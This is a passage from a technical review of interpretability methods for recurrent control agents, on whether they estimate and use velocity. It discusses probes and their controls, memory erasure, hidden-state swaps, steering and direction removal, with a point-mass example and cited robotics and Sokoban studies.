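$$\sin(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}) = \sin\theta_t\cos\theta_{t-1} - \cos\theta_t\sin\theta_{t-1}.$$

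A linear probe can't multiply its inputs, so if it recovers the velocity over the full range of angles, the agent's network must have done some of the calculation. A neural-network probe could do the whole calculation itself from two observations stored in the hidden state.

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) shows how flexible probes can mislead. The researchers trained some LSTM policies to walk with a robot whose physical properties varied during training, and others with fixed properties. They trained a separate network to predict those properties from the policies' hidden states. For most properties, its predictions were no more accurate for the policies trained with variation. The researchers suggest that an LSTM's compressed history contains enough information for the network to guess the properties approximately in either case.

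A direct check is to train the same probe on a window of raw positions. With an exact sensor, two positions and the last force determine the velocity, so no hidden state can do better. The comparison is more useful when the readings are noisy. With an error of 0.01 m in each position, a linear probe on the last two readings has a velocity error of about 0.14 m/s and an $R^2$ of 0.93. If a probe of the hidden state has an error of 0.02 m/s, the network must have combined more than two readings. The researcher can then lengthen the window to see how many readings the probe needs to match the hidden state. Networks with random weights also average over past readings, so the untrained control is still necessary.

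Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for language models in 2019, test how flexible a probe is. For the point mass, a researcher could divide the possible positions and velocities into small cells, give each cell an arbitrary number, and train the probe to predict that number. A probe that learns these numbers well could learn almost any function of what the hidden state contains, so its success with velocity is little evidence that the agent estimates velocity. Shuffling the velocities is a weaker check. It catches overfitting and errors in the train-test split, but it misses a probe that calculates velocity from two stored positions, because that probe will do badly on the shuffled values, as the check requires.

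Another approach is to account for how hard the task is for the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the correct answers to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. This total can differ greatly between trained and random networks even when the probe's accuracy is high on both.

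### Velocity given away by the action

For a policy that applies $u = -p - 1.4v$, the position and the force determine the velocity:

$$v = -\frac{p + u}{1.4}.$$

The readout calculates the force from the updated state, so that state must determine the force. If a linear probe can also recover the current position from the state, it can combine the two to recover the velocity perfectly. This is true of every network that follows the policy, whatever it stores. With the policy $u_t = -15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$, the same combination of force and position gives the average velocity over the last step. A high probe score on the updated state therefore adds nothing to what the agent's behaviour already shows.

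Probing the carried state instead doesn't always prevent this. A standard recurrent network carries forward the same vector that determined the last force. A probe can calculate the last velocity from the last position and force, then add $0.1u_{t-1}$ to get the current velocity.

The appropriate baseline is a probe that receives only the position and the force the network outputs before exploration noise is added. With noise of 0.35 N, the position and the executed force predict velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.80, while a hidden state that determines the force before noise still gives 1. The noise causes this entire difference, which could be mistaken for extra information about velocity in the hidden state.

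The next action had the highest score in the drone study by Conrad and colleagues because the policy chooses it from the same hidden state. Any variable that one can calculate from the action and the observation also scores higher for this reason.

A task makes a better test when the action reveals less about velocity. Under the time-optimal rule, the position and the force show only which side of the threshold the velocity is on. If a probe can distinguish 0.3 m/s from 0.6 m/s at the same position, when both are on the same side of the threshold, that information can't come from the action.

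### When a probe misses velocity

A low score can also be misleading. Suppose the time-optimal agent stores only the one bit it needs, which is the side of the threshold the velocity is on. If velocities at a given position follow a normal distribution, this bit predicts velocity with an $R^2$ of at most 0.64, and less if the threshold is far from the average velocity. A probe for the bit itself would be right every time.

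The agent may also use different coordinates from the researcher. If the point mass has to follow a target that moves at velocity $w$, the agent may store only the relative velocity $v - w$. When $v$ and $w$ are independent and have equal variance, a probe for $v$ then has an $R^2$ of 0.5. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found a similar dependence on coordinates in recurrent agents that forage for food. Probes could decode positions 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from the hidden state when those positions were relative to a fixed origin, but not reliably when they were relative to the agent.

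Some networks may encode velocity in a form that no linear probe can read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed an example by passing the full state of a cart and pole through a reversible nonlinear function, which loses no information. A linear probe did poorly on the output, while a nonlinear probe recovered the state almost perfectly. This may be less common in practice. Allchin's linear probe recovered too little of the hidden state in 106 of 153 tasks, and a nonlinear probe also recovered too little in 103 of those 106.

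A researcher can also probe the wrong part of the network. Conrad and colleagues fitted their probes to the LSTM's hidden state but not its cell state. They later compared interrupted and uninterrupted copies of the drone agent on identical observations. The cell state's contents accounted for the largest part of the difference between the copies' commands.

A network occasionally uses information that several kinds of probe fail to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which researchers changed language models' outputs by adding vectors to their internal activity. This worked in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where none of three decoding methods could read the answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that velocity is absent, unless the researcher has also tried nonlinear probes and other ways of expressing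 the motion.

### Decodable information that the agent doesn't use

Even when a network encodes velocity, the agent may not act on it. The clearest recent evidence on past observations comes from *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026), which examined vision-language-action models. These models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The main one, Octo-Small, receives the current and previous images. The models learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

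Liao and Cao first measured how well a ridge probe could recover the previous scene $s_{t-1}$ from the network's activity, and then how well it could recover only the part that the current image doesn't predict:

$$A_1 = R^2\big(h \to s_{t-1}\big), \qquad A_4 = R^2\big(h \to s_{t-1} - \hat s_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\hat s_{t-1}$ is the best linear guess from the current image. The point mass shows why the subtraction matters. If positions vary by 0.5 m and velocities independently by 0.5 m/s, the current position predicts the previous one with an $R^2$ of 0.99. What remains is $-0.1v$ when the mass is coasting, so the last 1 per cent of the variance contains all of the information about velocity. A memoryless agent would have an $A_1$ of 0.99 and an $A_4$ of 0. An agent that stores the previous position would score 1 on both.

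In Octo-Small, $A_1$ reached about 0.39, but $A_4$ did not exceed 0.019 in any of 81 versions of the probe. $A_4$ was 0.015 in a larger version of Octo and −0.011 in CronusVLA, which has a different design. With shuffled targets, the score was close to zero, as expected. Nearly everything the probes could decode about the previous scene was therefore also available from the current image. Liao and Cao point out that the models may still keep a more abstract record of the past, such as progress through the task, which their target doesn't capture.

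To test whether the past influenced the robot's actions, they replaced the network's activity for the previous image with activity from another episode. Octo's output is partly random, so it can change even when the activity is replaced with an identical copy, and they subtracted that change. The next table gives the remaining effect in Octo-Small, on a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (full dependence).

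| Layer | Current image visible | Current image blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

From layer 6 onwards, the replacement made little or no difference, though the previous scene could still be decoded with an $R^2$ above 0.30. Probes of these layers would find information about the past that no longer affects the action through that route.

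Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the past only as a fallback when the current image is missing. This is too strong, because their measurements show that the past has a substantial effect at layer 0 even with the image visible, though blacking out the image increases it. The small effect in late layers is also compatible with use of the past, since earlier layers may already have passed the information to the part of the network that chooses the action. In CronusVLA, the past had an effect of 0.050 with the current image visible and 0.036 with it blacked out, which suggests that CronusVLA uses the past routinely.

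These effects don't show that the models use motion. The replacement activity came from a different scene, so it could have changed the action even if the network treated the previous image as a second copy of the current one. When Liao and Cao changed the order of the images instead, the effect of the past fell to about zero in both designs, even though a policy that estimated velocity from two images should be sensitive to their order.

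In recurrent networks too, decoding a variable doesn't show that the network uses it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that linear probes could decode many task variables from networks trained on Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles, but removing the directions the probes found often affected performance no more than removing random ones. In one task where the state could be decoded from Allchin's agents, changing the hidden state along the probe's direction affected the action more than a random change did in three of five training runs, but not in the other two.

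The controls for probes can't show that an agent uses the velocity it holds, but they rule out other explanations of a probe's score:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Test on whole episodes that the probe has not seen | The probe recognises near-identical neighbouring steps |
| Pair hidden states with velocities from the same step of other episodes | The hidden state only tracks elapsed time |
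| Probe the current observation alone | Velocity follows from the current position |
| Fit and test a probe on disturbed episodes | Velocity is predictable only along the agent's usual paths |
| Probe the carried state | The probe relies on the newest reading |
| Probe untrained networks of the same type and size | The architecture alone makes velocity decodable |
| Give the probe a window of raw positions | The probe calculates velocity from a few stored readings |
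| Train the probe on arbitrary fixed targets | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost anything |
| Probe the position and intended force alone | The action gives the velocity away |
| Try nonlinear probes, relative velocity and the side of the threshold | A low score reflects the wrong probe or the wrong target |

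## How can one show that the agent acts on its velocity estimate?

To test whether an agent uses the velocity that a probe can decode from its hidden state, a researcher has to change the hidden state, keep the observation fixed, and check whether the action changes as predicted. The crudest change is to erase the whole hidden state. More specific options are to replace it with the hidden state from another episode, shift it along the direction thought to encode velocity, or remove its component along that direction. A more specific change allows a more precise prediction, but the test then depends more on having found the right direction.

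### Erasing or freezing the hidden state

A researcher can erase the agent's memory by setting its recurrent state to zero, or to its value at the start of an episode, either once or before every step. The researcher can also freeze the memory by holding the state at an earlier value. If the agent relies on its memory, it should perform worse under either change.

As with window ablation, however, the result depends on what replaces the memory. Suppose the researcher freezes the carried state in the point-mass task when the mass is at $p = 1$ and moving towards the target at 1 m/s. The next table gives the force from then on for three agents with a velocity gain of 1.4.

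| What the agent carries | Force after erasure | Force after freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | $-p$ | $-p + 1.4$ |
| Observer's number, $v - 2p$ | $-3.8p$ | $-3.8p + 4.2$ |
| Previous position | $-15p$ | $-15p + 15.4$ |

All six rules depend only on the current position, so the mass never settles. The oscillation grows at different rates, by 0.25 per cent a step in the first row, 0.9 per cent in the second and 3.7 per cent in the third. These agents rely on velocity equally, so the difference comes only from what a zero represents in each format. Freezing also moves the point about which the mass oscillates, from the origin to 1.4 m, 1.1 m and 1.03 m.

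Erasing an agent's recurrent state can do severe damage for reasons other than the loss of its velocity estimate. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated humanoid whose controller has 3,609 recurrent units. The humanoid walked successfully in 19 of 21 conditions. When the recurrent state was set to zero before every step, it failed in all 21, and every run ended within 1.3 s.

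This controller already receives the velocities of the joints and the rotation rate of the body, so of the robot's own velocities only the body's linear velocity is missing. Its update rule suggests a simpler reason for the failures:

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_t W + u_t B + b).$$

Here $u_t$ is the processed input, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.15 and 0.71, depending on the unit. With $h_t = 0$, each unit keeps only 15 to 71 per cent of its newly computed value and receives nothing from the other units. Setting $h_t$ to zero would therefore change the joint commands even if the memory held no useful information about the past, so Guan and colleagues conclude only that the controller depends on its recurrent state as a whole.

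### Memory interventions in a robot arm

A memoryless agent trained for the same task is a useful baseline for erasure tests. If erasure removes only information, the agent should do about as well as this baseline. If it does much worse, the intervention has broken something else.

*μVLA* (2026) adds 64 memory vectors to a vision-language-action model that learned to control a robot arm by imitation. In one task, the arm has to remember a colour that it saw briefly at the start. The model succeeded 94 per cent of the time with its normal memory and 9 per cent when random noise replaced the memory at every step, the same rate as a version without memory. When the memory was frozen after the first step, the model succeeded 36 per cent of the time, probably because the colour was already visible at that step.

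In another task, TakeItBack, noise cut the success rate from 99 to 21 per cent, and setting the memory to zero cut it to 0 per cent. A memoryless version still succeeded 87 per cent of the time, so most of the drop came from feeding the network values that did not occur in training.

The task closest to the velocity problem is InterceptMedium, in which the arm has to meet a moving object. Freezing the memory reduced success from 47 to 7 per cent, which *μVLA* cites as a collapse on a task that depends on dynamics. This drop doesn't show that the arm had been using the memory to track the object's motion, because the memoryless version succeeded in 39 per cent of episodes. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so the standard error of the 8-point gap between the intact and memoryless versions is about 7 points, and it isn't clear that memory helped at all. A frozen memory can be worse than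 none because it keeps supplying outdated information. The same effect moves the point mass's centre of oscillation to 1.4 m.

### An air-hockey defender that loses sight of the puck

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) designed a task in which memory clearly matters. A simulated robot arm defends a goal in air hockey, and every 20 ms it chooses where to move its mallet. It observes its joints, the positions of the mallet and puck, and whether the puck is visible, but never the puck's velocity. The puck is visible for the first 100 ms, during which the mallet can't move. Tracking then stops for up to 400 ms in the main experiments, and the puck's position reads zero.

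The test contained 90 alias pairs and 45 unpaired shots. In each pair, the puck's positions when tracking stops are at most 8.1 mm apart, but the two shots arrive from different directions and continue towards opposite sides of the goal. The mallet has not moved yet, so the agent's observations are identical once tracking has stopped. A controller that sees the puck's true state chooses clearly different actions for the two shots.

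Fan and Obst first trained a teacher, a recurrent agent that learns to predict its environment and is rewarded for saves. They compared it with a memoryless agent, also trained on reward. When the puck stayed visible, the teacher saved 99.6 per cent of shots and the memoryless agent 90.7 per cent, so the missing velocity reduced the memoryless agent's saves fairly little. When tracking was lost for 400 ms, the teacher saved 96.9 per cent and the memoryless agent 33.3 per cent.

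In a separate run, resetting the teacher's recurrent state at the moment tracking stopped cut saves from 96.0 to 50.2 per cent. The reset teacher still did better than the memoryless agent, so there is no sign here that the reset did much damage beyond removing information.

The reset removed information about the puck's position as well as its velocity, since both are hidden while tracking is lost. The overall drop therefore doesn't show how much was due to each. The experiment also didn't test a reset while the puck was visible. A figure caption in the paper reports that erasure during visible tracking has no effect, but according to the text, the reset was never triggered in episodes without a loss of tracking.

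Fan and Obst then trained smaller student networks to copy the teacher's actions. The students had the same input and output layers but different kinds of memory. One kind, the linear memory, consists of 64 running sums that fade at different rates, much like memory traces. The next table gives the percentage of shots saved when tracking was lost for 400 ms.

| Student's memory | All shots | Alias shots | Other shots |
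|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 64 numbers | 98.3 | 100 | 91.6 |
| GRU, 64 units | 97.8 | 99 | 91.6 |
| Window of ten puck readings | 86.0 | 94.6 | 51.6 |
| None | 44.4 | 50.9 | 18 |

The alias shots are better evidence about motion than the reset is, because the last visible position does not distinguish the two shots in a pair. The teacher saved 98.2 per cent of the alias shots. The memoryless student saved about half, as one would expect if it defended the same side for both shots in a pair.

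The window covers only 200 ms, so by halfway through the loss of tracking it no longer contains any real puck readings. The student with the window still saved 94.6 per cent of the alias shots. Fan and Obst could not determine whether this was due to the arm's current state, earlier actions or something else. Plausibly, the arm had already moved towards the correct side, and its position then indicated which side to defend.

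Fan and Obst also added random errors of 5 mm to the puck readings without retraining the students. The linear student still saved 98.5 per cent of shots, and the GRU 92.9 per cent. With these errors, a velocity estimate from two successive readings is off by about 0.35 m/s, so the puck's predicted position would be off by about 14 cm after 400 ms. Fitting a line to all five visible readings would reduce the position error to about 3 cm. The linear student may therefore combine more than two readings, although the alias shots may require it to remember only the side.

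The study did not probe or change a velocity variable. It shows that these agents rely on memory when the puck disappears, but that memory could hold a velocity, several past positions, or which side to defend.

### Swapping hidden states between two histories

With an alias pair, a researcher can also replace a memory without putting the network in an unnatural state. Suppose the point mass is at $p = 1$ in two episodes, moving at +0.5 m/s in one and −0.5 m/s in the other. Under the policy $-p - 1.4v$, the force is −1.7 N in the first and −0.3 N in the second. The researcher swaps the two carried states just before the agent reads the position. In the first episode, the velocity part of the force should then change from −0.7 to +0.7 N, bringing the total to −0.3 N, and the reverse should happen in the second.

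Swapping memories is much safer than erasure because each memory after the exchange is still one that the network could have had at that position. Swapping also lets one predict a particular force, whereas erasure lets one predict only that the agent will do worse.

The researcher must swap the state carried over from the previous step, before the agent updates it. If the readout uses only the updated state, swapping the updated states always swaps the forces, regardless of what the agent remembers. The two histories should also differ only in motion. If one episode had a steady wind or started much earlier, the swapped memory may also contain information about the wind or the time.

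Swapping the carried state within an alias pair doesn't show whether the agent stores velocity or previous position. An agent that stores the previous position holds 0.95 m in one episode and 1.05 m in the other, and exchanging these values gives exactly the same forces as exchanging +0.5 and −0.5 m/s. To tell the two apart, the researcher can swap between episodes with the same velocity but different positions. In the next table, an agent whose mass is at 1.0 m receives the carried state from an episode with the mass at 1.1 m. Both masses move at +0.5 m/s, and the correct force is −1.70 N.

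| What the agent carries | Number taken from the other episode | Force after the swap (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity, used without further correction | 0.5 | −1.70 |
| Observer's number, $v - 2p$ | −1.7 | −1.42 |
| Previous position | 1.05 | −0.30 |

Only the agent that carries velocity itself is unaffected. An observer that stores its velocity estimate and the last position as two separate numbers gives the same result as the observer in the table, because it also corrects the estimate using the difference between positions. The test therefore shows how the carried state affects the force, not how the network divides the information among its units. The positions should be close together, because the mismatch between position and memory makes the combination less natural.

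Li and colleagues found that agents' hidden states settle into loops in mazes and games. When they transplanted a settled hidden state into a new run, that run settled after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomizing the dimensions most closely related to behaviour removed this benefit, while randomizing the others did not. The transplanted memory concerned the maze or game level, not velocity.

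Fan and Obst's task is well suited to a swap experiment. Swapping the teacher's recurrent states between the two shots in an alias pair when tracking stops should make the arm defend the wrong side. Its save rate on those shots should fall well below the roughly 50 per cent achieved by an agent that has to guess. Fan and Obst did not report this experiment.

### Steering along a velocity direction

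Steering changes the hidden state only along the direction that a probe uses to read velocity. If the probe's weights are $w$, the smallest shift that raises its reading by $\delta$ is

$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the updated state of a point-mass agent consists of its current and previous positions, and the readout computes the force as $-15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$. A velocity probe takes the difference between the positions with weights (10, −10). To raise its reading by 0.1 m/s, the researcher adds 5 mm to the current position and subtracts 5 mm from the previous one. The force changes by −0.145 N, compared with the −0.14 N expected from a velocity gain of 1.4. The difference arises because the edit also moves the current position. A shift of the same size that adds 5 mm to both positions changes the force by only −0.005 N.

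Steering can also show that an agent does not use a velocity estimate it computes. One of the agents described earlier follows the same policy but also runs a Kalman filter whose output never reaches the readout. When readings are noisy, a probe would rely mostly on the filter's estimate because it is the most accurate, but shifting that estimate would not change the force.

The sign of the change in force matters as much as its size. For example, a memoryless agent might apply $u = -p$ and hold only the current position in its hidden state. In ordinary episodes, position predicts velocity through $v \approx -0.48p$, so a probe can estimate velocity fairly well from this state. Raising the probe's estimate by 0.1 m/s means lowering the stored position by 0.21 m, which changes the force by +0.21 N. This response scales with the size of the edit and is larger in magnitude than the predicted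 −0.14 N, but it has the wrong sign because the edit changed the stored position. A researcher who measured only the size of the response would wrongly conclude that the agent uses velocity.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used such a measure. The study probed two networks that had learned to predict the next screens of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and in one of them Zhang shifted the hidden state along probe directions for the positions of the ball and the paddle in Breakout. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, and at the largest strength the paddle shift had about 16 times the effect of the ball shifts. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But none of the variables was a velocity, and larger shifts would have larger effects along almost any direction to which the network is sensitive. The study also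 doesn't report whether the predicted ball moved in the intended direction, or how much a random shift of the same size changed the predictions.

Earlier work on the board game Othello set a stricter standard. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) took a network that predicts legal moves and changed its internal activity until a probe decoded a board with one altered square. The paper then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the activity simply by adding a probe direction to it.

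### Changing plans in Sokoban

The clearest steering results in recurrent reinforcement-learning agents come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent sees the whole board, so it uses its memory to plan rather than to find hidden variables. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read out this plan by predicting, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

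They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added probe vectors to the agent's cell state to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively. The 27.8 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 38 points across five sets of random vectors, so some random edits must have worked quite often, which makes the box result more convincing. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the new route after an edit.

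*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used harder levels and the smallest edit that raises a probe's output to a chosen value. The next table shows, for two probes, how well each predicts and how often editing along it changes the action as intended. The F1 score measures prediction accuracy, with a maximum of 100. The last column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions works.

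| Probe | F1 score | Intended change of action | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe for the agent's direction predicts reasonably well, but editing along it rarely works. They changed only the current square, and they suggest that the unedited squares may have conflicted with the edit. They also report that strong edits can make the agent act randomly, while weak ones may do nothing. Bush and colleagues edited the same kind of variable and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but they changed several squares, repeated the edits at every step, and used levels designed for the purpose. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that the agent ignores the variable.

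Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) later examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores planned box moves in particular channels of its hidden state, and that the weights between these channels extend a plan square by square. If researchers could trace a velocity estimate in this way, from the readings to the hidden state and on to the force, they would not have to rely on a probe to find the direction in the hidden state that encodes it.

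### A velocity edit in a world model

Liu and Chen (2026) ran the closest experiment to steering a velocity, in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network with a 192-dimensional hidden state to predict the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. They tested whether a single edit to the hidden state could make the network predict the motion that would follow if one disc's velocity suddenly changed.

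The researchers used the network's own responses instead of a probe direction. They gave it pairs of histories that were identical until the last observation, where one velocity component differed, and recorded the resulting difference in the hidden state. From 1,024 such differences they extracted a few main directions, then fitted a linear formula that turns a requested velocity change into a shift along those directions. They added this shift to the hidden state once and let the network predict 12 further steps without new observations.

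Four directions were enough, but one or two were not. The system also has four velocity components, though Liu and Chen don't claim that each direction corresponds to one component. They repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks and tested cases with and without a collision separately. To pass a test, a network had to meet all the criteria on at least 80 per cent of the edits. Two networks passed both tests. The third passed with collisions but reached only 71 per cent without them. Random shifts of the same size did not produce the requested motion in any of the three networks.

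Edits of position show why such controls are necessary. When Liu and Chen tried to move a disc by a small amount, the predicted motion was close enough to the requested motion to pass the test in all three networks. But it also passed when they made no edit, so passing was not evidence that the edit had worked.

This is good evidence that a small, specific change in a recurrent network can act as a change of velocity. However, the network predicts motion and does not choose actions. It also receives each disc's velocity directly whenever the disc is visible, so it doesn't have to infer velocity from positions, and its training included sudden velocity changes like those in the test.

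When steering an agent, it may be better to shift its hidden state by the difference between two naturally occurring states than along a probe's weights. If the point-mass agent's updated state holds its current and previous positions, changing the velocity by 0.1 m/s at a fixed current position changes only the previous position, by 1 cm. Shifting the state by this difference changes the force by exactly −0.14 N. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) compares the two approaches in language-model agents, using random and shuffled shifts of the same size as controls.

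### Removing the velocity direction

Removal leaves the agent without velocity information instead of giving it false information. The researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction. For the agent that holds two positions, this replaces both with their average, and the readout then gives

$$u_t = -0.5\,p_t - 0.5\,p_{t-1}.$$

For a mass at $p = 1$ moving at +0.5 or −0.5 m/s, the forces were −1.7 and −0.3 N before the removal and −0.975 and −1.025 N after it. The agent should therefore treat the two members of an alias pair almost alike while still responding to position.

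Removing one direction from the hidden state is often not enough, because the network may hold several copies of the same information. Liu and Chen mention three methods for removing linearly represented information. INLP fits a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the information. LEACE achieves the same in one step while changing the hidden state as little as possible. Amnesic probing removes a property in this way and then measures how the network's behaviour changes. These methods may not remove information that the network stores nonlinearly.

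Removing velocity from the hidden state can also remove information about position. In ordinary point-mass episodes, position alone predicts velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.64. A method that makes velocity unreadable by any linear probe therefore has to remove the part of position that is correlated with velocity, which leaves only 36 per cent of position's variance. If the readout depends on the hidden state for position, the agent may then fail because it has lost track of where the mass is. To avoid this, one can fit the removal on episodes with random pushes, in which position and velocity are nearly independent, and check that a probe can still read position afterwards.

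The researcher has to repeat the removal at every step, before the information can spread. An agent that carries the previous position stores a new one at every step, so a single removal affects only one force. In Liu and Chen's network, only 2 to 3 per cent of an edit's influence remained in the four original directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the hidden state, so removing those directions later would miss most of it.

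### A change of action with the right sign and size

The decisive test would be to edit a velocity direction in a recurrent control policy that has to infer velocity from positions, then measure the change in action. A limited search found no study that does this. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering strengths of 0, 4 and 8 moved a physical quantity by 0, 0.134 and 0.255, but in a representation that the researchers had built by hand. *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2024), which is closer to control, found that a walking policy was more sensitive to its estimate of body velocity than to its other estimates. But that policy had a built-in estimator, so the result doesn't show that training on reward alone would produce one.

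Suppose a researcher studying the point mass measures the agent's velocity gain from behaviour, for instance by shifting the sensor reading, and finds that it is 1.4 N per m/s. Editing the velocity estimate by −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2 m/s should then change the force by +0.28, +0.14, −0.14 and −0.28 N, at different positions and for either direction of motion. Shifts of equal size along the position direction or random directions should not reproduce this pattern, and a probe for position should give the same reading before and after the velocity edit.

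The gain comes from a separate experiment, so the researcher can't adjust it to fit the result. An unnatural hidden state could easily make the agent perform worse, but it is unlikely to change the force by the right amount in both directions.

Some policies should respond abruptly to an edit of the velocity estimate. The time-optimal agent always pushes with 1 N in one direction or the other, and at $p = 0.5$ it switches direction when the velocity passes −1 m/s. If the true velocity is −0.8 m/s, an edit of −0.1 m/s should not change the force, but an edit of −0.3 m/s should reverse it.

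How long the effect lasts also helps distinguish kinds of memory. Suppose the researcher replays a recorded episode, including the recorded forces, and edits the carried state once to raise the velocity estimate by 0.1 m/s. An agent that carries only the previous position should change its force by −0.14 N at that step and not at all afterwards. An agent with the $L = 2$ observer should change it by −0.14 N, then −0.11 N, then −0.09 N, as new readings correct the false velocity.
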